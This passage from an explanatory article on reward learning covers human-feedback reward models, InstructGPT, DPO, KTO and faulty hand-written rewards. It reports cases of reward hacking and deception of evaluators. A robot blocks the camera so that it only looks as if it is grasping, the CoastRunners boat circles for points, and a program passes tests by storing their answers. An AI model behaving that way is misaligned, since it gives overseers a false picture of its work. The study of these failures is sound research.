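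Early comparisons come from a policy that plays badly, with many missed balls and few well-placed shots, so the reward model learns that missing is bad but learns little about winning. As the policy improves, it reaches situations unlike any that people have judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. DeepMind explains that if the model predicts too much reward for those situations, the policy learns to seek them out. With continuing feedback, an evaluator would see clips of the endless rallies and could prefer other clips.

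Continuing feedback helps only if the evaluator can see the problem. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its gripper between the object and the camera, which only made it look as if the robot was grasping the object. The evaluators approved, and the reward model learned their judgement correctly. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

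### Losses for approvals and ratings

A reward model can also learn from single approvals. The matching loss treats the score as a prediction of whether the evaluator will approve:

$$P(\text{approve}) = \sigma(R), \qquad \ell = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(R) & \text{if she approves}\\ -\log\bigl(1-\sigma(R)\bigr) & \text{if she disapproves}\end{cases}$$

A score of 1 now means a 73% chance of approval, and a score of 0 means a 50% chance. The formula is the comparison loss with the other item's score replaced by 0, which stands for the evaluator's own standard.

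For ratings, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, used the squared error between the rating $v$ and the predicted score:

$$\ell = (v - R)^2$$

If an evaluator rates a clip 8 out of 10 and the predicted rewards of its steps add up to 6, the loss is 4.

| | Approval | Rating | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Look at one item and press a button | Look at one item and place it on a scale | Look at two items |
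| Information | At most 1 bit | Up to 2.3 bits on a five-point scale | At most 1 bit |
| If the evaluator becomes stricter | Good items start to fail | Scores fall for the same quality | No change, if she judges both items by the same standard |

These limits are rarely reached. Once evaluators approve 95% of a policy's answers, each approval or disapproval carries only about 0.3 bits on average. Comparing two good answers can still be informative, because the evaluator has to choose between them.

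A change in the evaluator's standards does the most damage when it coincides with an improvement in the policy. Suppose that over a month, a policy's answers improve by one point on a five-point scale and the evaluator becomes one point stricter. Her average rating stays the same, so a reward model fitted to all the ratings learns to score the new answers no higher than the old ones. Having her compare answers instead of rating them cancels out a general rise in strictness, but doesn't help if she changes her mind about what matters, for example by starting to prefer short answers.

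Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores mainly for consistency, though they reported no measurements of it. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues found that ratings, comparisons and four other types of feedback all gave competitive results across ten simulated tasks. But a program generated their feedback from the true reward, so the ratings did not become stricter over time, as a person's might.

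### From game clips to chatbot answers

Ouyang and colleagues used the same approach in 2022 to turn GPT-3, which could only continue a text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. They employed about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate the contractors' demonstrations. The contractors then ranked between 4 and 9 of the model's answers to each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons. Because these comparisons overlap heavily, the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

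The researchers built the reward model from a language model. They removed the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, and trained the network to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it was used to train a policy with 175 billion, because training larger reward models could be unstable.

In the third step, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts for which the researchers had collected no human judgements. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. PPO limits how much the policy can change in one update, because a large change based on a few samples can ruin the policy.

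Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. When the answer was supposed to use only text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, and the researchers reduced this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the third step.

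When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the labellers put helpfulness first in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model could learn only the standard used in its training data.

### The KL penalty

The policy in the third step did not simply maximise the reward model's score. It maximised

$$E\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

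where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model from the imitation step. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of $\log\bigl(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$ over the new policy's answers, so it is 0 if the policy has not changed and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference rarely gave. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers that people judged, where the reward model is most reliable, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

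This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, rewrite the objective for a single prompt as

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\bigr)$$

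The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is a cost that disappears only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the reference policy gives a vague answer to a question 90% of the time and a clear one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the clear answer 1 point higher. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the clear answer by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| | Reference policy | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
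|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 10% | 23% | 86% |
| Vague answer | 90% | 77% | 14% |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.07 | 1.58 |

With the stronger penalty, the policy still gives the vague answer most of the time, although the reward model scores the clear one higher. With a weaker penalty, the policy gives the clear answer most of the time.

Lowering $\beta$ also makes errors in the reward model more harmful. Suppose the reference policy gives some strange answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above everything else. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives that answer about once in 6,700 attempts. At $\beta = 0.25$, it does so 99.8% of the time, which is an extreme case of over-optimisation.

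### DPO trains without a separate reward model

Training with PPO requires a policy, a reference policy and a reward model, and the policy has to write new answers throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), solves the equation for the optimal policy backwards. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, it asks for which reward a given policy would be best:

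$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. This leaves a loss that depends only on the policy, the reference and the human choices:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

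Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.

DPO gives the same result in the earlier example. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy raised the clear answer's probability from 10% to 23%, a log ratio of 0.84, and lowered the vague answer's from 90% to 77%, a log ratio of −0.16. The log ratios differ by 1, which is also the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers. If 73% of evaluators prefer the clear answer, DPO reaches this policy directly from their choices.

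Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The update is large when the language model's implied scores rank the pair wrongly, and small when they already rank it correctly by a wide margin. In the DPO paper's experiments, the model could degenerate without this weighting.

They tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human evaluators preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the original summaries and PPO won 26%. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization (2025)* describes DPO as more stable than reinforcement learning and much simpler to implement.

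Despite these results, a separate reward model can still be useful because it can score new answers to any number of unlabelled prompts. DPO in its basic form learns only from a fixed set of pairs of answers, often written by an earlier model. This resembles the *Pong* experiment in which feedback came only at the start. Developers can collect fresh comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeat the training, but people, or a model of their judgement, must make those comparisons.

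### KTO learns from single approvals

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt. Chatbot users usually see only one, which they may approve or disapprove of. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that can learn from these judgements of single answers. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and feel losses more strongly than gains.

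KTO uses the policy's implied score $r = \log\bigl(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$ and compares it with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the whole policy has moved from the reference policy. *SLIME* (2026) writes the loss in a compact form:

$$\ell_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\bigl(1-\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\bigr) & \text{if the answer is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

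The loss falls when approved answers become more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for unequal numbers of approvals and disapprovals. If users disapprove ten times as often as they approve, for example, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each approval 10 to 15 times the weight of a disapproval.

KTO's loss has no logarithm around $\sigma$, which changes how it treats surprising examples. Suppose an approved answer has an implied score 5 points below the reference point, with $\beta = 1$. The ordinary approval loss, which uses a logarithm, would push the score up with a force of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. KTO pushes with a force of less than 0.01. This helps if the approval was an accident, but it also means the policy learns little from an answer that was good in a way it had not yet learned. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM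 Responses via Latent Information (2025)* shows that for a simple yes-or-no classifier, KTO becomes a form of logistic regression with this kind of damping.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment they discarded 90% of the desirable answers, and KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the data. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO, though some other settings of $\beta$ and $\lambda_D$ reduced KTO's score to between 43% and 45%.

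They also tried a much cruder method, which gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, then trained on these existing answers with a version of PPO. It did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. This suggests that part of these methods' success comes from the loss function and does not depend on having comparisons.

The evidence for KTO on real approvals is less direct. The researchers started with datasets of comparisons and labelled each preferred answer desirable and each rejected one undesirable. But a user who saw only the rejected answer might have approved of it. To get closer to real use, they kept only one answer per prompt in a test with the Mistral 7B model. The model trained with KTO beat the dataset's example answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the one trained with DPO, with margins of error of about 4 points. KTO had 72% less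 data, so matching DPO was already a good result. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization (2025)* has since extended training on single-answer feedback to language models that refine a whole text in several passes.

### One score for people who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has one true score and that evaluators differ only through random error. When evaluators hold different standards, training still combines their views into one score per answer.

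Suppose evaluators compare a blunt, a balanced and a flattering reply to someone who asks for an opinion on a poem. Six in ten like the blunt reply best, then the balanced one, then the flattering one. The other four like the balanced reply best, then the flattering one, then the blunt one. Evaluators see each pair equally often.

| Reply | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Fitted score |
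|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60% and 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Balanced | 40% and 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Flattering | 40% and 0% | 20% | 0 |

The reward model gives the balanced reply the highest score and predicts that 58% of evaluators would choose it over the blunt one, but only 40% do. No single set of scores can produce the actual percentages for all three pairs.

The reason lies in the comparison loss. It is lowest when, for every answer $i$, the predicted win rates add up to the actual ones:

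$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of evaluators who prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$. The left side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the scores must rank the answers by their average win rate. This is the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed, in *Distributional Preference Learning*, that ordinary preference learning combines conflicting judgements by this rule.

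The Borda count favours compromises, which may be what a developer wants. But the result also depends on which answers are in the data. The blunt reply would win with 60% if the flattering one were left out. A slight preference also counts as much as a serious objection, because a choice does not record how strongly someone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people may be applying different standards.

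The KL penalty then affects how strongly the policy favors the majority's answer. Suppose a reference policy gives two answers equally often and 73% of evaluators prefer the first. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the first answer 73% of the time. At $\beta = 0.25$, it gives the first answer 98% of the time and the minority's choice only 2% of the time.

A strong penalty can have the opposite effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that if the reference policy favours the minority's answer strongly enough, the optimal DPO policy will still give that answer more often than the majority's. This happened in the earlier example, where 73% of evaluators preferred the clear answer but the policy gave it only 23% of the time. The same would happen with a separate reward model, since the optimal policy is the same. KTO with equal weights always makes the majority's answer relatively more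 likely, but it therefore follows the majority more closely, which developers may not always want.

All these methods also leave open whose judgements to collect. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### Human judgements beside AI graders

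Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward for language models. Liu, Shi and Sun still present imitation, reward modelling and PPO as the standard pipeline in 2026, but they also cover training on AI feedback and on verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards come from checking an answer automatically, such as the solution to a mathematical problem. AI feedback is a closer substitute for human judgement, because a language model can also compare answers for tone or helpfulness.

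In one early form of AI feedback, people write down criteria for a quality such as harmlessness, and a language model uses them to choose between answers. Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, or apply DPO to them, just as they would with human choices. People still set the standard, but they state it in words instead of applying it to thousands of cases. This brings back the problem that people can often recognise good work more reliably than they can describe it.

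AI graders also make most of the routine measurements. Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4 against people before relying on it. In comparisons of DPO's summaries with PPO's, GPT-4 agreed with individual evaluators 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions. The evaluators agreed with each other 65% of the time, so by this measure GPT-4 was as good as another person.

The overall results were less reassuring. People preferred the summaries of a model trained only by imitation to those of a model trained with PPO in 43% of comparisons. GPT-4 did so in only 27%, or 32% when its instructions also asked which summary was more concise. The researchers added that question because GPT-4 otherwise preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A grader's consistent preference for length does not average out as random errors do, and a policy trained on its choices would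 learn to write longer summaries.

GPT-4 is an old model, and later graders may not share this bias, but checking whether they do still requires human judgements of the same answers. People can also supply the data for learning a grader's criteria, as the experts who compared research reports did.

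## Human feedback compared with hand-written reward functions

A hand-written reward function needs no evaluators, no reward model and no guesses about how quickly people react. It is usually the better choice when someone can write one that captures the task. But designers often wrongly believe they have done so, and they may discover the mistake only after training.

### The main differences

| | Hand-written reward function | Human feedback |
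|---|---|---|
| Who can supply it | Someone who can program and can measure the outcome | Anyone who can recognise good behaviour |
| Cost of one more score | Almost nothing | A person's time, unless a reward model stands in for her |
| Cost of a new requirement | New code and a new weight, then retraining | New instructions and new judgements, then retraining |
| Inspection | Anyone who reads code can see what it counts | The judgements are on record, but a reward model's reasons are hard to read |
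| Consistency | The same behaviour always gets the same score | People disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements |
| Unforeseen cases | The formula applies regardless | A person can react to them, while a reward model extrapolates |
| Typical failure | A high score for behaviour that nobody wanted | Approval for behaviour that only looks good |

Suppose the owner of a household robot wants it to stop scuffing the walls. With a hand-written reward function, the manufacturer adds a line that subtracts points for each scuff, provided the robot can detect one, and somebody has to decide how many points to subtract. With a reward model, nobody has to choose that number, but people have to compare new clips unless some of the clips they already compared happened to show scuffs.

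A coded reward is also easier to check, because a designer can calculate the reward for a given behaviour before training anything. A reward model is a large neural network, so developers have to test it by scoring examples. The raw scores can mislead them, because two reward models can give quite different scores and still have the same best policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) sets out which changes to a reward function leave the best policies unchanged.

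People handle unforeseen cases better than a hand-written reward function does, but only while they are giving feedback. Once they stop, the reward model has to extrapolate from earlier feedback, as it did when the *Pong* agent played endless rallies.

### What a coded reward does well

A hand-written reward function works well for chess. A program can award 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and it can score a million games without the fatigue that would affect a human rater. The rules determine the result of each game, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

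*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) uses chess to contrast the two kinds of signal. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal model of a task with states, actions and rewards.) Knox and Stone call human feedback "informationally rich yet flawed" and coded reward "poor yet flawless". The chess reward is 0 until the game ends, so it gives the learner no direct help with any particular move. A human trainer can respond to a blunder within seconds because she knows where it leads, but she also makes mistakes, gets bored and may have low standards.

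A coded reward can also lead to solutions that no evaluator would have thought of. Suppose a chess program gives up its queen for an advantage that appears 20 moves later. A trainer who doesn't foresee the advantage will punish the move, and a learner that follows her judgement will stop playing it. A learner rewarded only for winning will keep playing the move if it leads to wins. This is one reason to expect learners to reach a higher level of performance with coded rewards than with human feedback, as they did in Tetris.

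However, a coded reward is "flawless" only by definition, because in the formal model the reward function determines which behaviour counts as best. That behaviour may not be the intended one, and a learner that is free to find unexpected solutions will also find some that the designer did not want.

### A boat race without a finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course rather than for making progress around it. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

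The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, the practice of giving a learner extra rewards on the way to a goal. The points for targets were supposed to encourage racing, but they made circling the best policy. This is a positive reward cycle like those people created by praising virtual dogs, but it came from a game's scoring rules.

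OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have stopped the agent from going in circles. This is plausible because anyone watching could see the problem, but the post doesn't include a test of it.

### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

A video game's score is easy to criticize as a reward function because its designers never meant it for training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined reward functions that researchers had written for training. It reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and studied ten in detail.

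One of their tests compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer that the car stay parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate the return of both trips for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator:

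$$r = \Delta d + 0.05\,\Delta v - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o) - 0.00002\,\Delta c$$

Here $\Delta d$ is progress along the route in metres and $\Delta v$ is the change in speed in km/h. The terms $\Delta s$ and $\Delta o$ measure changes in how much of the car overlaps the sidewalk and the other lane, and $\Delta c$ is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km route and a speed of 60 km/h.

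| | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | +500 | 0 | +1,000 |
| Speed | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Collision damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving the lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

The penalty for the damage from a total wreck equals the reward for driving 0.02 millimetres. The car also loses the 500 points it would have earned on the rest of the route, so a learner that can drive safely would still score higher by doing so. But a learner that is certain to crash would score higher by setting off than by staying parked.

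The two reward functions that passed this test failed a stricter one. Suppose a car that sets off arrives safely with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway. Setting off is exactly as good as staying put when

$$G_{\text{stay}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One reward function for crossing intersections gave returns of 0.8 for arriving, −1 for staying put and −10.1 for crashing. The break-even probability of arriving is therefore $p = 9.1/10.9$, or about 0.83, so a car that crashed in one of every six crossings would have about the same expected return whether it went or waited. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving was worth the risk with a crash about every kilometre. The researchers estimated that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

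These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. A low crash penalty can also be justified, because a beginner that crashes constantly may respond to a high penalty by staying still, and then it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves.

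The papers gave little sign that their low penalties were a temporary measure of this kind. Knox and colleagues studied ten of them in detail. Eight used reward shaping, and none of these explicitly separated the shaping from the true goal. One of the eight described a racing car that always steered to stay in the centre of the track because its reward function encouraged this, even though there was a better racing line.

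### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Eight of the driving papers' research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward function, trained a car on it, and adjusted the function's weights until the car drove acceptably.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied this process with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. Each spent an hour on a task set in a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The participants wrote the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

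A simple reward function of 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise was correct, and the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added extra guidance, and 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task in at least some grid layouts.

One participant wrote a reward function that gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward function was to stay at the water and drink forever, even though its ranking of the four states looks sensible.

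A rough calculation shows why. If food and water are nine steps apart, the agent earns 0.3 per step on the way to the food, 1 per step for about ten steps of eating, and −1 per step on the way back, when it is hungry and thirsty. The total is 3.7 points over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food. Staying at the water earns at least 0.17 per step, even if the agent is thirsty a tenth of the time. With food and water only three steps apart, the round trip earns about 0.49 per step, which is clearly better than staying, so a designer who tested only that layout would not notice the mistake.

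Most participants (83%) reasoned by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues identify this as the main cause of the faulty rewards. The experts used rewards to rate the agent's situation, much as the dog trainers did, but the algorithm added those ratings up, so the same mismatch arises whether a trainer or a programmer provides the rewards.

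Trial and error also led participants to fit their reward functions too closely to particular learning algorithms. Twenty-two participants tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had tried another that did much better than their submission with some standard algorithm. With one such algorithm, a participant's early reward function produced about 138,000 steps without hunger over all of training, and the final version produced about 1,000.

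In a separate experiment without participants, Booth and colleagues trained the same algorithm on 5,196 reward functions, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings of the reward functions had a correlation of only 0.07. A reward function that does well in training may therefore suit only the learner the designer used, so a good result is weak evidence that the function describes the task correctly.

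The participants were mostly students who spent an hour on one toy task, unlike engineers designing rewards for a product. Neither the study by Booth and colleagues nor the driving review included a system trained on human feedback for comparison. They show that experts often write faulty rewards, but they don't prove that evaluators would have done better. The best remedy for the hungry agent was a simpler reward function.

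### Shaping without changing the goal

A simple reward for success is often correct but slow to learn from, so designers add rewards that guide learning. These can change which policy is best, as happened in *CoastRunners*. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to add them without doing so.

In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) explains the method with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn $(-1+3)-1 = 1$ point. Without discounting, the bicycle can collect these points forever. The example comes from a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle got a reward for driving towards its goal but no penalty for driving away. It rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

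Ng and colleagues' solution is to give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to make the bonus for each step depend on the change in potential:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the bicycle, the potential could be −3 times the number of steps left to the goal, with $\gamma = 1$. A step forward then adds a bonus of 3 points, and a step back subtracts an extra 3. The bicycle therefore loses 2 points in total by going forward and back, the same as before the designer added any bonus.

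The same thing happens over a whole attempt. Adding up the discounted bonuses for $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an attempt can end, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the task never ends, the discount factor shrinks the other term to nothing. Either way, the total bonus depends only on where the learner starts. A bicycle that starts four steps from the goal collects 12 bonus points however winding its route. Every policy's return rises by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

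Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, only a bonus that is a difference in potential is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

Their guarantee does not cover how fast the learner finds the best policy, and a badly chosen potential can lead it the wrong way for a long time. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the state value under the best policy. With this choice, the action value becomes

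$$Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

which is the advantage. It is 0 for the best action and negative for every other, and even a myopic learner can find the best action from the shaped reward. Since people's feedback also roughly resembles an advantage, trainers may naturally provide something close to good shaping, but without the guarantee.

Nobody knows the ideal potential before solving the task, so designers estimate it. On a grid where moves succeeded about 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such shaping has the same effect on learning as using the potential for the learner's initial action values. The potential therefore gives the learner a first guess that it can correct through experience.

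### Eight ways to combine feedback and reward

Knox and Stone compared eight ways of adding human feedback to a coded reward. A trainer first taught a TAMER learner, which built a model $\hat H(s,a)$ of her feedback. Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then learned the same task using both the coded reward and $\hat H$.

| Where the feedback enters | How it works |
|---|---|
| Reward | Add $w\hat H(s,a)$ to the coded reward and gradually reduce $w$ |
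| Input | Give the learner $\hat H(s,a)$ as an extra feature |
| Initial values | Train $Q$ to match a multiple of $\hat H$ before learning starts |
| Values throughout | Add a fixed multiple of $\hat H$ to $Q$ wherever the algorithm uses it |
| Available actions | Add the option "do what TAMER would do" |
| Choice of action | Choose the action with the highest $Q + w\hat H$ and gradually reduce $w$ |
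| Control | Let TAMER choose with probability $p$ and gradually reduce $p$ |
| Potential | Use the highest $\hat H$ in each state as its potential |

They tested these methods on the mountain car task, where the coded reward was −1 for every step before the car reached the top. They used feedback models from two trainers and two versions of Sarsa, one starting with high action values and the other with low ones. In the methods where the influence of feedback faded, it fell by 2% after each attempt, halving about every 34 attempts.

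Knox and Stone counted a method as successful if it beat both Sarsa alone and TAMER alone on either total reward over many attempts or performance at the end. Several methods succeeded, and there were gains on both measures. In a 2012 follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone tested four successful methods on a second task. They also let the trainer give feedback while the learner was already learning from the coded reward.

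A trainer's mistakes affect each method differently. Adding her feedback to the reward changes the goal for as long as $w$ is large. If the feedback only affects which actions the learner tries, bad advice wastes time but doesn't change the goal, because the learner still updates its action values from the coded reward alone. Using the feedback as a potential is also safe, but it discards information, because a potential records which states are promising, not which action the trainer approved of.

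Knox and Stone wanted the influence of feedback to fade so that the best policy would stay the same. This makes sense for the mountain car, whose coded reward was correct, but it would not help the racing boat. A trainer could steer the boat around the course at first, but as her influence faded, the coded reward would again favour circling. Human feedback can correct a faulty reward only if it remains part of what the learner maximises.

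### Rewards that a program can check

For language models, developers increasingly use rewards that fall between a hand-written formula and a person's judgement of each answer. The simplest are verifiable rewards, where a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.

A common way to learn from such rewards is to have the model answer the same problem several times. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct answer has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. The reward is as sparse as the one for winning at chess, and it works only on problems the model can already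 solve some of the time.

Human judgement enters before training, when someone chooses the problems and writes the solutions or tests. The resulting check is exact, but it covers only what that person thought to check. If a sorting program is tested on three lists, a program that stores those three lists in sorted order passes, even though it can't sort anything else. Similarly, a mathematics checker that compares only final answers gives full marks for a lucky guess.

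Many requirements have no automatic check. Liu, Shi and Sun list safety, politeness, tone and creativity among the qualities that are hard to capture in a single correct answer. A developer can therefore train the same model on test results for its code and on human comparisons of its explanations.

### Written criteria with points

A rubric is a list of written criteria, each worth some number of points. A language model reads an answer, decides which criteria it meets, and adds up the points:

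$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the number of points for that criterion. People choose the criteria and their point values, and may also check a sample of the grader's decisions.

The points in a rubric can go wrong in the same way as the weights in a driving reward. Suppose a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of eight less important things, such as using plain language and asking about medication. An answer that does all eight but never mentions an ambulance scores 8 out of 13, while one that only says to call an ambulance scores 5. The author can fix this by giving 0 to any answer that doesn't say to call an ambulance, but only if she notices the problem.

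A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model trained on comparisons because anyone can read the criteria, but the grader's interpretation of them is harder to see. Even people interpret written criteria differently, as the physicians did when they used medical criteria to judge chatbot answers.

Writing good criteria is also difficult, as the study of research reports showed. Its best criteria came from a model that had learned to write rubrics from the experts' comparisons.

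### Reward code written by a language model

A language model can also write the reward function. A person describes the goal in words, and the model turns the description into code. This lets people who can't program supply a coded reward, and anyone who reads code can still inspect it.

Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, describe the weaknesses of this approach. The code may contain errors, and people often find it easier to criticise a result than to state precisely what they want. If the description leaves something out, the reward function probably will too.

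Researchers have therefore made the process iterative. The language model writes a reward function, another algorithm trains a policy on it, and the language model revises the code based on the policy's performance. In some systems, a program measures that performance, but Martín-Urcelay and colleagues note that such a program rarely exists in practice. In others, a person compares the resulting behaviours, so her judgement shapes the reward function through both the description and her choices.

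This is trial-and-error reward design with a language model as the designer. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that it could have the same weakness, because repeated revision may produce a reward function that works for one learner but fails with others. A person could also apply the driving tests before any training, for example by checking whether the generated code gives a crash a higher return than staying parked.

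### Turning comments into rewards

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues let evaluators comment in their own words and used a language model to turn each comment into labels for particular states. In their main experiment, an agent had to follow a path that only the evaluators could see, across a grid containing landmarks such as a chair and a clock. After watching the agent move, an evaluator might write that the first two steps were correct and that the agent should then go above the clock. The language model would label the first two squares and the one above the clock as good.

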